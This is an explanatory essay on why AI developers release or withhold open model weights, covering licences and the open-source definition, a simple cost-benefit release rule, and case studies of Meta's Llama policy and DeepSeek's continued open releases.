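# Open-weight AI commitments and how developers revised them as their competitive positions changed

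## What open weights are and why a company releases them

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, anyone can download. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and people can use it only through the developer's products or an API, a paid interface for outside programs. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have argued for years over which arrangement serves the public better, and several have since changed what they release. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points to two of them. Meta made the weights of its Llama models widely available through 2025, then introduced Muse Spark in April 2026 without downloadable weights. OpenAI kept its best models closed but added an open-weight family, gpt-oss, in August 2025.

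A developer may revise its commitment to open weights because its convictions have changed or because its circumstances have. To tell which, outsiders first need to understand what a company gives away when it releases a model and what it can expect to get back.

### Weights, licences and the term "open source"

Training a language model means adjusting billions or trillions of numbers until the model predicts text well. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, describes these numbers as dials, and their settings hold much of what the model has learned. Anyone who has a file of these numbers and enough hardware can run the model in private. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data to change how it behaves.

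The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the research by an international group of experts, describes a scale of openness for AI models. The least open are models no outsider can use, such as Google's Flamingo. Next are models offered through an app (Midjourney v7), models offered through an API (Claude 4), and models that customers can fine-tune through an API without seeing the weights (GPT-5). Open-weight models such as Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1 are more open still. For the most open models, developers also publish the training code and data, with or without limits on use.

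"Open source" is a stricter term than "open-weight", though companies often use it for both. The Open Source Initiative, which has maintained the definition of open-source software for nearly three decades, published a definition for AI on 28 October 2024. It says people must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it. Because people need the materials to exercise those freedoms, the developer must also publish the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The same conditions apply to calling the weights alone open source. The developer does not have to release the data itself, a gap that BigDATAwire's *OSI Open AI Definition Stops Short of Requiring Open Data* (2024) pointed out the same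 day. Meta immediately rejected the definition, as SiliconANGLE's *OSI clarifies what makes AI systems open-source* (2024) reported. Its Llama models do not meet the definition, because their licences restrict use and Meta did not publish the training code.

The Initiative left open whether weights legally need a licence, but in practice developers attach one, and it can greatly restrict what users may do with the model they download. A licence can forbid certain uses or require anyone who modifies the model to share the result on the same terms. It can also set a licence threshold, a size or revenue limit above which a user needs permission or must pay. Llama's licence set one at 700 million monthly active users, which Goldman (2025), in *Why OpenAI caved to open-source*, interpreted as a way to limit the ability of companies like OpenAI to build on Llama.

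These clauses can have legal consequences in the European Union. The EU's AI Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from some documentation duties. A model does not qualify if its licence withholds any of the rights to access, use, modify and redistribute it, according to Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you*. It also does not qualify if the provider makes money from it, directly or indirectly. This includes dual licensing, where some users get free terms and others pay, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). A developer can therefore lose the exemption because of a licence threshold that most users never notice. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that providers of models that pose systemic risk have extra duties whether or not the models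 are open.

### A release is permanent and a promise is not

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* regards as a real barrier for casual users, but anyone with a private copy can upload it elsewhere. A company that finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model can fix it for every user by changing the version on its own servers, whereas users of an open-weight model decide for themselves whether to install a fix. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore calls for tests of worst-case misuse, including deliberate retraining for harm, before a release.

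This permanence covers only the model that is already out. A company that has published three generations of weights can keep the fourth to itself, and nobody loses anything they held before. Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, builds the asymmetry into a formal model of a profit-maximising firm. Write q for the quality of the firm's model, q_B for the quality of the best free alternative, and β for the discount that the firm applies to future income. A prime marks next period's value. In simplified form, the worth of an open model (V_O) and of a closed one (V_C) are:

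V_O(q) = profit from own products + β · V_O(q′)

V_C(q, q_B) = profit from own products + API revenue + β · max{V_O(q′), V_C(q′, q_B′)}

The "max" appears only in the second line because a firm that stays closed for another period can still choose either course afterwards, while opening is permanent. In exchange, the open firm gets faster improvement, since outsiders' work raises q′ along with its own.

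### What a company gains by releasing

The oldest commercial argument concerns complements, products that people buy together, such as cars and petrol. When one gets cheaper, demand for the other rises. In *Strategy Letter V* (2002), published on Joel on Software, the programmer Joel Spolsky argued that a company should therefore want the complements of what it sells to be as cheap as possible. On his account, IBM paid for open-source software because it was becoming a consulting company, and consulting is a complement of business software. Netscape gave away its browser to sell servers. Spolsky acknowledged that companies do not always act on this reasoning. Netscape's managers may simply have gone along with their programmers, who happened to hit on a scheme that served the company. Sun sold hardware but promoted the Java language, which worked against Sun by making hardware interchangeable.

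The clearest present-day case is the chip company Nvidia. 鲍, in *英伟达开源战略升级*, an August 2026 article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, sums up its strategy as giving away the model and selling the computing, because whoever trains or runs an open model needs the chips, networking and software that Nvidia sells. Three direct customers brought in 54% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to 26 April 2026, and Amazon and Google are building chips that could replace Nvidia's. Thousands of smaller firms running their own models would reduce the risk of relying on a few large customers. To pursue this strategy, Nvidia paid US$6 billion to license technology from the model developer Poolside and hire about 100 of its engineers, according to Liang (2026), in *Nvidia bets on open models to lift GPU usage*. In December it launched Nemotron 4 Super, as Martindale (2026) reported in *Nvidia debuts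 new AI models at GTC Washington*. In its own announcement, Nvidia gave American technology leadership as the purpose. Bryan Catanzaro, one of its vice-presidents, was plainer, as quoted in The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open source AI gap*: "It's in our interest to make the ecosystem diverse and strong everywhere."

On an earnings call on 1 February 2024, Meta, which makes its money from advertising, gave investors different reasons for releasing its models openly (Meta, 2024). Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that outside scrutiny made the models safer and cheaper to run. He said that if other firms standardised on Meta's tools, Meta could build their innovations into its products more easily. He added that openness helped with hiring because researchers like to work on systems that others will use.

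Habibi provides some evidence on the outside work. The study compared the activity of about 6,400 language-model researchers and about 4,800 programmers outside AI on the code-sharing site GitHub, before and after Meta released the first LLaMA in February 2023. The researchers' activity rose by 40 to 140% relative to the comparison group, depending on the method and the period. It had already been rising a little, and Habibi makes no strong causal claim. In public code, the increase was clear only among academics. The study measured all kinds of activity, so it doesn't show how much of this work was useful to Meta.

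Releasing weights also lets a company that is short of chips rely on other companies' hardware to run its model. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, because it didn't have enough hardware to meet demand. It still planned to publish the weights. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Krywko that this would open up the capacity that outside hosts had already built, in effect making them part of Moonshot's distribution. Chan thinks American export controls on advanced chips make this approach more attractive to Chinese firms but don't fully explain it. Open weights also reach customers that an API cannot serve, such as a bank that will not let its data leave its premises or a factory whose machines have no internet connection.

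### What a company gives up

The most direct loss is income from paid access, because a customer who can download a model may run it in-house or rent it from a cheaper host. The developer can still keep some of that income. Alibaba charges for running its open Qwen models on its own cloud, as Xu and colleagues note, and Moonshot can keep selling subscriptions and API access. How much income a developer keeps depends on the alternatives. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) summarises research that found that the shares of open and closed models in one marketplace moved with their relative price and capability.

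A release can also help competitors, who can study the weights and build on them. OpenAI once gave the prospect of Chinese firms doing so as a reason for not releasing models. Xu and colleagues point out that a release can help competitors in a less obvious way, because a customer who has learned to adapt one open model with public tools can reuse part of that work when switching to another supplier.

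Releasing weights also creates a risk of misuse, because anyone who has them can train away the model's refusals, and the developer can't monitor what happens next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it is unclear who should be held responsible when someone modifies an open-weight model to cause harm. That uncertainty is another drawback for a company with large assets.

Many developers compromise by releasing a weaker model openly and selling access to their most capable one. Google, for example, releases Gemma openly and sells access to Gemini. Naveen Rao of the data company Databricks predicted in 2025 that OpenAI would do the same, with an open model that was big but not too big, because it could not afford to undercut its own paid models. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) cautions that such lightweight releases may suit only a limited range of uses.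 The number of releases is therefore a poor measure of openness without a comparison of how capable the released models were and how capable the ones the company kept back were.

### A simple release rule

All this fits into one inequality. A company releases a model if

**a + c + v > p·r + k**

On the left, *a* is the value of wide adoption to the company's other business, *c* is what the company saves through outside work, and *v* is the value it places on openness for its own sake. On the right, *r* is the revenue it could earn by selling access, *p* is the share of that revenue it would lose by releasing the weights, and *k* covers the other costs, such as helping rivals, misuse, liability and losing the option to wait.

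The figures below are invented and are in millions of dollars. They describe one company that places no value on openness (v = 0), with a + c fixed at 400 and k at 100.

| Situation (invented figures) | r | p | Gain from releasing, a + c | Cost of releasing, p·r + k | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little paid business | 50 | 0.6 | 400 | 130 | Release |
| Large paid business | 2,000 | 0.6 | 400 | 1,300 | Withhold |
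| Large paid business, good free rivals | 2,000 | 0.1 | 400 | 300 | Release |

While the company sells little access, releasing its weights loses it almost no revenue. As its paid business grows, it stops releasing weights, which happens once r passes 500 if p is 0.6. Competitors then publish models nearly as good for free. Customers who wanted a free model can already get one, so withholding weights no longer protects much revenue, and once p drops below 0.15 the company starts releasing weights again. Its preferences stayed the same through both reversals. But a spokesman could have defended each decision on principle, and someone who read only the speeches would have thought the company's principles had changed twice.

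Habibi's results are consistent with this. In the formal model, a firm releases its AI model openly if it has a small lead over the best free one, and keeps it closed past a certain lead. Among 86 actual AI models, an extra 10 points (out of 100) over the best open model on MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, was associated with a 10 to 11 percentage point lower chance of open release. For-profit developers were less likely than others to release their models, but Google, Meta and Microsoft were about 21 percentage points more likely to do so than other for-profit firms. That fits the idea that companies with many products of their own have more to gain from a better shared model. These are correlations from the early years of the industry. The formal model also implies that a firm with a narrow lead profits when the open community grows stronger, while a firm with a wide lead profits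 when it grows weaker. Both have a reason to lobby accordingly, so companies' public arguments about openness, like their releases, may depend on their market position.

The rule leaves out the customers' side, which can complicate the pattern. Xu and colleagues study an incumbent that expects a rival to arrive later and whose customer gets better at using its model with practice. If practice helps the customer little, the incumbent opens fully, charges a high fee and lets the customer leave when the rival appears. If practice helps more, the incumbent restricts openness to keep the customer. If practice helps a great deal, the incumbent lowers its fee and restricts openness less, because the customer's experience with the model is now a reason to stay. "Openness" in their model includes documentation and tools, and the incumbent always charges a fee, so the result does not apply directly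 to free downloads. Still, a firm that closes as competition approaches may have the same motive as a firm that opens.

### What a release reveals about conviction

An outsider can infer a positive minimum for *v*, the value a company places on openness itself, only from costly openness, which means releasing weights when the company's own commercial interest favours withholding them. If the company with the large paid business and no good free rivals had released its model, it would have accepted costs of 1,300 for commercial gains of 400, which would mean it valued openness at more than 900. When the company had little to sell, or once good free rivals had arrived, a release would have been worthwhile even if the company mildly disliked openness.

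A company's decision to withhold a model's weights is weak evidence that it doesn't value openness. If the company with the large paid business keeps its model closed, we can infer only that it would give up less than 900 million dollars for openness. A company willing to give up 800 million dollars would make the same choice as one unwilling to give up a cent, and we couldn't tell them apart from the release record.

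The floor also depends on the accuracy of the estimates behind it, and outsiders rarely see the figures. Overlooking a benefit to the company makes a release look more altruistic than it was. If adoption and outside work had been worth 1,000 to the company instead of 400, the floor would drop from 900 to 300.

Safety concerns blur the picture further, because they tend to move together with commercial ones. Many experts judge a release by its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already make possible. When good free models are around, one more adds little risk and also costs its developer little revenue. When a company is far ahead, both the danger and the forgone income are at their highest. A leader that closes its models out of caution and a leader that closes them for profit will often act at the same moment. (The *International AI Safety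 Report 2026* warns, though, that many small additions to risk can add up to a large one.)

Scholars of international relations have long studied the similar problem of how a government can make its intentions believable. In a 2023 brief, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied their concept of costly signals to AI. These are statements or acts for which the sender suffers a loss if it backs down. Some involve a loss from the start, and publishing weights against one's interest resembles these. With others, the sender makes a public commitment and loses something only if it breaks its word. A promise to release future models is of this second kind, and how much it constrains the company depends on the wording.

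### How firmly a company has promised

A company that says "we will release the weights of every model we train" has made an unconditional promise. It breaks that promise the first time it withholds a model, and anyone can check whether it has. Companies rarely make such promises about all their future models. Moonshot came close for a single model when it stated a plan to publish Kimi K3 by 27 July 2026, with no conditions attached.

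Far more often, a company describes its current practice and listeners take the description for a promise. On the February 2024 call, Zuckerberg described open release as Meta's long-standing strategy and added, as quoted in VentureBeat's *Inside Meta's AI strategy*, "I expect it to continue to be the right approach for us". That is a forecast about what will suit Meta, so if Meta later closed a model, the forecast would be wrong but Meta would not have broken a promise.

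A promise with a reserved exception falls between these. The developer states in advance a condition under which it will not release a model, for example "we will publish our models unless testing shows that they would help someone build a weapon". A company that withholds a model under such a clause may be keeping its promise, but usually only the company knows what the tests found and whether it withheld the model because of that finding or because of a sales forecast. Outsiders can check at least part of this if the exception names a test and a threshold, but if it only mentions being "responsible" or "careful", the company can withhold any model it likes.

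## Meta's case for openness, 2023 to 2024

Meta announced LLaMA, a language model with up to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) presented it as part of the company's "commitment to open science", since a small model that performed well would let researchers without large computing budgets study the technology. But Meta licensed the model only for noncommercial research and granted access case by case, which it said would prevent misuse (SiliconANGLE, 2023). By July 2024, Meta was giving away a model that competed with the best closed ones, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had become one of the industry's most prominent advocates of open release.

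### From LLaMA to Llama 3.1

Meta controlled access to LLaMA for about a week, until someone posted the model on the forum 4chan on 3 March as a torrent, a file that users download from one another, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Legislators and regulators criticised Meta over the leak, VentureBeat later reported. Meta said it would not end its open research practices, according to Fortune (2023). Because of the leak, LLaMA's wide circulation is poor evidence of what Meta wanted. The rise in outside research that Habibi measured after February 2023 also followed a release that Meta had tried to restrict.

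Meta first allowed commercial use of its weights with Llama 2, in July 2023. Zuckerberg acknowledged a year later, on Meta's *Second Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call* (2024), that this model was a generation behind the best available. On 18 April 2024 Meta released two Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, while still training one with 405 billion. Zuckerberg said the smallest Llama 3 was nearly as powerful as the largest Llama 2. Meta released the 405-billion-parameter model on 23 July as part of Llama 3.1. Zuckerberg called it the first open model at the frontier, competitive with the top closed models and ahead of them in some ways. By November, people had downloaded Llama models more than 600 million times, according to Fortune (2024).

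The models Meta gave away had therefore become much more valuable in a year, but its income from AI had not kept pace. Susan Li, the chief financial officer, told investors in July 2024 that she did not expect generative AI products to bring in meaningful revenue that year.

### The 700 million threshold

From Llama 2 onwards, most businesses could use the models commercially for free, but a company with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission. Zuckerberg explained the limit to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Mark Zuckerberg*, an interview published the day Llama 3 was released. He said he did not want to stop the largest companies from using Llama, but if Microsoft or Amazon were going to resell it through their clouds, they should talk to Meta first and give it a share of the revenue. He did not know how significant that income would be.

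Goldman read the clause less generously, as a way to hold back competitors such as OpenAI. Meta's choice of threshold gives this reading some support, because a count of monthly users measures the size of a company's audience and has little to do with resale. A small hosting firm could resell access to Llama without reaching the limit, while a social network with a billion users would need permission even to run Llama inside its own app.

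In July 2023, the Open Source Initiative objected that Llama 2 was not open source because Meta restricted how people could use it (Shibu, 2024, *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’ He’s Pushing*). Very few companies are large enough to need Meta's permission, but the objection stands as long as any do. Zuckerberg more or less conceded the point when he told Patel that the licence was a very permissive open-source one "except that we have a limit for the largest companies". LWN's *Zuckerberg* (2024), a post on a news site for Linux developers, called Llama's open-source status "debatable at best" but granted that it was more open than many alternatives. Some of the site's readers were harsher, including one who thought that people could reasonably argue over whether weights alone make a model open, but that the licence was unquestionably proprietary.

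### What openness would do for the world

Zuckerberg published his fullest defence of the policy, a letter titled *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, alongside Llama 3.1. He argued that open release was good for developers, Meta and the world.

Zuckerberg began with Linux, the free operating system that displaced the proprietary versions of Unix that large technology companies had each developed. He expected AI to go the same way, and told investors a week later that people would look back on Llama 3.1 as the start of that shift. The history of Linux shows that a free product can overtake well-funded closed ones, but it is less useful for predicting what happens to a model that one company trains. Programmers can read the source code of Linux and carry on the work if a contributor leaves. A reader of LWN pointed out that a model's weights are more like a compiled program, and the training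 data is more like source code. Outsiders could adapt Llama 3.1, but they depended on Meta to train the next generation, and Zuckerberg himself told Patel that there was a limit to how far they could take a model without one.

Zuckerberg wrote that open AI would be safer than the alternatives. He had explained why to Patel in April. A very capable AI, he said, might be like a person who travels back a year or two in time knowing every security hole found since, and who can therefore break into almost any system. Open-source software has helped society deal with such holes because many people inspect it and a fix can spread to banks, hospitals and governments instead of staying in one company's products. He argued that if strong AI is widespread too, an attacker with a weaker model will have less success against a system protected by a stronger one.

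Patel objected that anyone with the weights can train away a model's safeguards, and that biological weapons may not be like software, where defenders can fix vulnerabilities. Zuckerberg accepted the point about safeguards. He responded to the point about biological weapons by saying he didn't know that everything worked the way computer security does. He added that developers could try to keep certain knowledge out of a model, but a sufficiently bad actor could still be a danger if nobody else had AI to counter him. The analogy with software is also weak because Meta cannot repair copies of Llama already in circulation, however soon wide scrutiny finds a flaw.

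Zuckerberg also argued that open release would stop power from concentrating in a few companies. He told Patel that concentrated AI could be as dangerous as widespread AI, and that he lay awake worrying about an untrustworthy government or company having a far stronger model than anyone else's. Commenters on LWN found this funny coming from the head of Meta, whose apps had more than 3 billion daily users. Still, a free Llama gave developers an alternative to renting models from OpenAI or Google, though it spread the ability to use and adapt a strong model much more widely than the ability to make one.

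### What openness would do for Meta

Zuckerberg was frank in the letter about Meta's own interests. He described building services within Apple's limits as a formative experience, and complained that Apple imposed arbitrary rules, blocked features and took a cut of app sales, usually 30%. He did not want competitors to have the same control over Meta in AI.

That is a good reason for Meta to have its own model, but Meta could have kept the model private. On the July earnings call, Zuckerberg argued for releasing it on the grounds that models are ecosystems. Meta wanted better tools, more efficient ways of running Llama and chips designed for it, and could not produce all of these alone. Keeping Llama private, he said, would have made it less valuable even for Meta's own products.

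Zuckerberg also thought that Meta would lose little by sharing its models. AI development was so competitive, he wrote, that releasing any given model would not give away a massive advantage over the next best one. The technology writer M.G. Siegler thought this a good point for the race as it then stood, but expected the race to slow down eventually. The argument also depended on Meta not being well ahead, because a release would then give its rivals something they could not get elsewhere. Skeptics quoted in The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024) attributed Meta's openness to its late start in AI, which gave it a reason to open up the field with a free model. But Zuckerberg was aiming for Llama 4 to be the most advanced model in the industry.

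His most direct commercial argument was that Meta's business was not selling access to models, so releasing Llama did not undercut its revenue. The company's accounts support this. Meta (2024) reported revenue of $134.9 billion for 2023, of which $131.9 billion, nearly 98%, came from advertising. Platformer's *Meta unleashes its Llama* noted that, unlike Google and OpenAI, Meta sold no AI subscriptions and said it had no plans to. In the release rule, *r* was therefore close to zero.

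But Zuckerberg had not ruled out such a business. On Meta's *First Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call* (2024), three months before the letter, he listed several ways to build "a massive business" from AI, including business messaging, advertising, and charging people to use bigger models and more computing power. The letter accurately described how Meta made its money in July 2024, but it gave developers no assurance about how Meta would make money later.

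The arguments that wide scrutiny makes AI safer and that concentrated AI is dangerous would still apply if Meta were ahead of its rivals and had subscriptions to sell. A large lead would, if anything, give Meta more power to share. The commercial arguments hold only while outsiders' work is useful to Meta, comparable models are available elsewhere and paid access brings in little. In 2024 both sets of arguments favoured release, so which mattered more to Zuckerberg cannot be inferred from Meta's behaviour that year.

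### What Zuckerberg told investors

Investors had reason to ask why Meta was giving its models away, since it expected to spend up to $40 billion on capital investment in 2024, much of it on servers and data centres, and significantly more in 2025. Besides the benefits he had listed in February (safety, efficiency, standardisation and recruitment), Zuckerberg gave a defensive reason on Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2023 Results Conference Call* (2024): other open models would be available anyway. If so, keeping Llama closed would have protected very little. He also said Meta's products would remain distinctive because it had its own data and kept its product designs private.

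As 2024 went on, Zuckerberg put more weight on costs. In April he named cost efficiency as one of the main areas where he expected open release to help. In October, on Meta's *Third Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call* (2024), an analyst asked how improvements to Llama got back to Meta. Zuckerberg answered that outside researchers published their improvements, which Meta could easily adopt because the researchers had worked on Meta's own system. He said that if someone worked out how to run the model 20% more effectively, Meta would save a huge amount of money. He added that Nvidia and AMD were tuning their chips to run Llama well, and concluded that open release was "good business for us".

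The 20% was hypothetical, as was the 10% behind his estimate to Patel of billions or tens of billions of dollars in savings. As an example of savings Meta had already made, he cited the Open Compute Project, through which it had published its server and data centre designs. Other companies adopted the designs, suppliers made the equipment in larger volumes, and Meta saved billions. The chipmakers' work on Llama resembles this fairly closely. Improvements from researchers are harder to predict, and a better way of running Llama would also help everyone else who used it.

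Executives have to justify spending to shareholders, so the emphasis on these calls does not show that Zuckerberg cared only about money. In February he told the same audience that Meta believed deeply in open source. But by his own account every release up to Llama 3.1 was good for Meta, so none of them was a case of openness against the company's interests.

### What Meta reserved

Zuckerberg described the limits of the policy most explicitly in the April 2024 interview with Patel. He said that he strongly favoured open source, but added, "I haven't committed to releasing every single thing that we do". He said Meta would keep a model closed if its capabilities changed in kind and Meta felt that releasing it would be irresponsible. He was optimistic that this would not happen in the foreseeable future.

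Patel asked what kind of change would qualify. Zuckerberg found this hard to answer in the abstract. He said that any product can behave badly, and that what mattered was whether Meta could mitigate the behaviour once it appeared. Later Patel said he wished Meta had a written framework, like those at other developers, listing the findings that would rule out a release. Zuckerberg called this a fair point about existential risks, but said Meta was concentrating on harms that people could already cause with the models, such as fraud and violence. The safety exception therefore had no test or threshold, and outsiders could not tell whether it applied to a future model.

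Zuckerberg also reserved commercial exceptions. When Patel asked whether Meta would release a totally safe model that had cost $10 billion to develop, Zuckerberg replied, "As long as it's helping us then yeah." He explained that Meta had always released its infrastructure and kept its products, and that nobody expected it to publish Instagram's code. He could imagine the model becoming "more of the product itself", which would make releasing it a trickier calculation because Meta would be turning its own product into a commodity. He did not think the industry had reached that point.

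Elsewhere in the interview, he joked that investors seemed to think of open source as the interval before a company makes its technology proprietary, much as people in ancient Rome thought of peace as the interval before the next attack. He thought the investors were wrong, but the conditions he had given Patel left Meta free to make its own technology proprietary.

### Whether Meta made a promise

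Some of Meta's language in 2024 sounded like a promise. In a July blog post, reproduced in Geek News Central's *Mark Zuckerberg Argues That ‘Open Source AI’ Is The Path Forward* (2024), the company wrote that it "is committed to openly accessible AI". Meta had also written of its commitment to open science when it announced LLaMA, which it made available only to approved researchers, so readers could not tell from the word "committed" how much Meta would release or on what terms.

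In his letter, Zuckerberg wrote that Llama's path to becoming the industry standard was to be competitive, efficient and open "generation after generation". Shibu understandably took this as a sign that open source was Meta's long-term strategy, but the sentence only describes what Meta would have to do to reach a goal. Meta could close its models without contradicting the letter's sentence if it gave up that goal or found another way to reach it.

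Li probably came closest to an unqualified assurance of future open releases. On the July call she told an analyst that Meta expected a solid return on its AI investment "while we're also open sourcing subsequent generations of Llama". She attached no condition, but she mentioned the releases in passing while answering a question about capital spending. Meta also opened its earnings calls by warning that forward-looking statements rested on current assumptions and that it had no obligation to update them.

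None of these statements is an unconditional promise to release future models, but developers could still feel misled if Meta changed course. In the letter, Zuckerberg urged them to build on Llama as a long-term standard and did not repeat the conditions he had described to Patel three months earlier. In July 2025, he wrote that Meta would need to be careful about what it released. *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’* (Nolan, 2025) described this as a shift. The emphasis had changed since the letter, but Zuckerberg had already claimed the freedom to withhold models in April 2024.

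## DeepSeek and Ai2, which kept releasing their models

In July 2024, the month of Zuckerberg's letter, a Chinese interviewer asked DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, whether he would eventually close his models as OpenAI and Mistral had. "We will not change to closed source," he replied, and he named no exceptions. DeepSeek has kept releasing its main models, and so has Ai2, an American non-profit. Their circumstances help show what a developer needs to keep its release policy while others change theirs.

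### Why Liang said DeepSeek would stay open

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that Liang also founded. He said in 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023) that he had set up a separate company to build the models because they had no direct connection with finance. High-Flyer paid for everything. In the 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, Liang said he had no short-term plans to raise capital. He said bans on shipments of advanced chips were the problem, and money never had been.

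Liang argued that closed source protects a company only temporarily when a technology is changing fast, since even OpenAI could not stop others from catching up. He saw DeepSeek's lasting advantage as a team that kept learning. He called openness more a cultural act than a commercial one, and said it helped attract engineers, who find it rewarding when others follow their work. He also wanted to build a technical community in China, where he thought many chip projects struggled for lack of one. Other companies could build products on DeepSeek's models while DeepSeek concentrated on research.

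He added that open source and publishing papers "do not cost us anything". If so, DeepSeek gave up little by releasing its models in 2024. It did sell API access, but at a small margin over cost. Its V2 model, released that May, cost about a seventieth as much to use as OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and set off a price war among Chinese developers. Liang said that winning users from those developers had not been the main purpose.

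### V3, R1 and the January 2025 sell-off

In December 2024, DeepSeek released the weights of V3, a general-purpose model, under its own licence, which allowed commercial use but prohibited some applications, including military ones. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model trained to work through a problem in writing before answering. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. Its MIT licence lets anyone use, modify and sell the model, and has no licence threshold. Users could also distil R1, which means training another model on its outputs.

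In its technical report on V3, DeepSeek put the training cost at $5.576 million, which it calculated by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip use by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It said the figure covered only the final training run and left out earlier research and trial experiments. The figure also left out salaries and the price of buying the chips. DeepSeek acknowledged having 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, but ChinaTalk cites the analyst Dylan Patel's best guess that it had access to more than 50,000 chips of a newer generation. DeepSeek later put the cost of the additional training that turned V3 into R1 at $294,000, which again covered only computing time.

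Many people nevertheless compared the $5.6 million with the entire budgets of American developers. By 27 January, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States, according to the encyclopedia article *DeepSeek (chatbot)*. Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation* reported that technology shares fell around the world. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value that day because investors feared that developers would need fewer of its chips.

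### How R1 changed the calculation for rivals

R1 was a more lasting threat to competitors than a cheap closed model, whose owner can later raise the price. Any cloud company could run a copy of R1, and DeepSeek could not withdraw those copies or raise their price. From then on, a developer selling access to a model of similar quality could charge little more than the cost of running it.

R1 lowered the share of paid revenue that a developer would lose by publishing its own weights (*p* in the release rule). It also lowered the marginal risk of releasing a comparable model, which accounts for part of *k*. Both effects made release more attractive to companies that had been selling access. Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company needed a different open-source strategy. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes that Baidu, which had kept its models closed, began to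 release the weights of some of its flagship models.

Although R1 could push another company towards openness, it made openness less useful to Meta, which sold no access to its models and gained from other people building on Llama. R1 was a better free model with a more permissive licence, which gave developers a reason to build on it instead. This lowered *a* and *c*, the benefits Meta could expect from its next release.

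### The V4 models

DeepSeek published previews of two V4 models on 24 April 2026, again under the MIT licence. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them at a time. In *DeepSeek V4*, Willison (2026) thought it was the largest open-weight model to date and almost at the frontier. DeepSeek charged much less for access to its models than OpenAI, Google or Anthropic charged for theirs, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*.

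In August, DeepSeek briefly appeared to have withheld a flagship model. It offered an updated V4-Pro only through the API, and Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)*, could not at first confirm that the weights would follow. He then updated his post to say that DeepSeek had published them. In October, DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash, a mid-sized model that also accepts images, under an MIT licence. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, found the licence notable when other developers were writing more restrictive terms. DeepSeek's licences had become more permissive since V3.

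### Outside investors and two governments

DeepSeek's finances changed much more than its releases. Liang met investors on 20 May 2026, according to OODA Loop's *DeepSeek’s Liang Wenfeng Breaks His Silence*, and minutes of the four-hour meeting leaked in July. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, which draws on the minutes, reports that business customers were the company's largest source of revenue. DeepSeek earned nothing when they ran its models on their own machines, so that revenue must have come from the API. Liang mentioned a hypothetical figure of hundreds of millions of dollars in business revenue for the year, and hoped that profits would lead to a successful stock listing.

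(ChinaTalk also cites DeepSeek's calculation from early 2025 that R1's API earned $562,027 a day, at a profit of 545% over cost. DeepSeek reached that total by pricing all its traffic at R1's full rate, including free use, and said its real income was substantially lower.)

In June DeepSeek closed its first outside funding round, worth more than $7 billion. Dina (2026) reports in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* that Liang put in a controlling share himself and that the largest outside backers were the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL. By November DeepSeek had raised nearly $16 billion more, some of it from powerful state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. The investors together hold 17.3% of the company and include the state-owned carriers China Mobile and China Telecom, according to Yicai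 Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. China Mobile put in about 7.7% of the round, so it owns only a little over 1% of DeepSeek.

The round valued DeepSeek at about $91.7 billion, more than 90 times the business revenue Liang had mentioned. Investors who pay that much expect far higher sales. If those sales come from the API, DeepSeek will lose more by publishing its best model than it did in 2024, when Liang could say that the company lost nothing by being open.

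Government pressure on DeepSeek has mostly come from outside China. In October, the US Department of Homeland Security restricted DeepSeek and its models in federal civilian procurement. The same month, China's commerce ministry proposed requiring developers to get approval before sharing frontier models abroad. Brand and Lambert thought the reaction to the proposal was overblown, because the draft provides for automatic approval of open-source technology, but they noted that Beijing could later use the system to regulate its AI industry. So far, openness has suited Chinese policy, so Liang has not had to defend it in a serious conflict with his own government. He told investors that DeepSeek bought Huawei chips mainly to support a domestic hardware industry, and ChinaTalk thinks he sees value in aligning with Beijing on technological independence.

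### Whether DeepSeek has paid for its openness

R1 is one possible example of a release that cost its developer money, though DeepSeek may well have gained more than it lost in sales. In January 2025 no other free model matched R1, so DeepSeek could have kept the weights and charged far more for access, as a company looking for quick profit probably would have. But DeepSeek had funding from a hedge fund and too few chips to serve the world alone, and the release brought it fame that years of advertising might not have bought.

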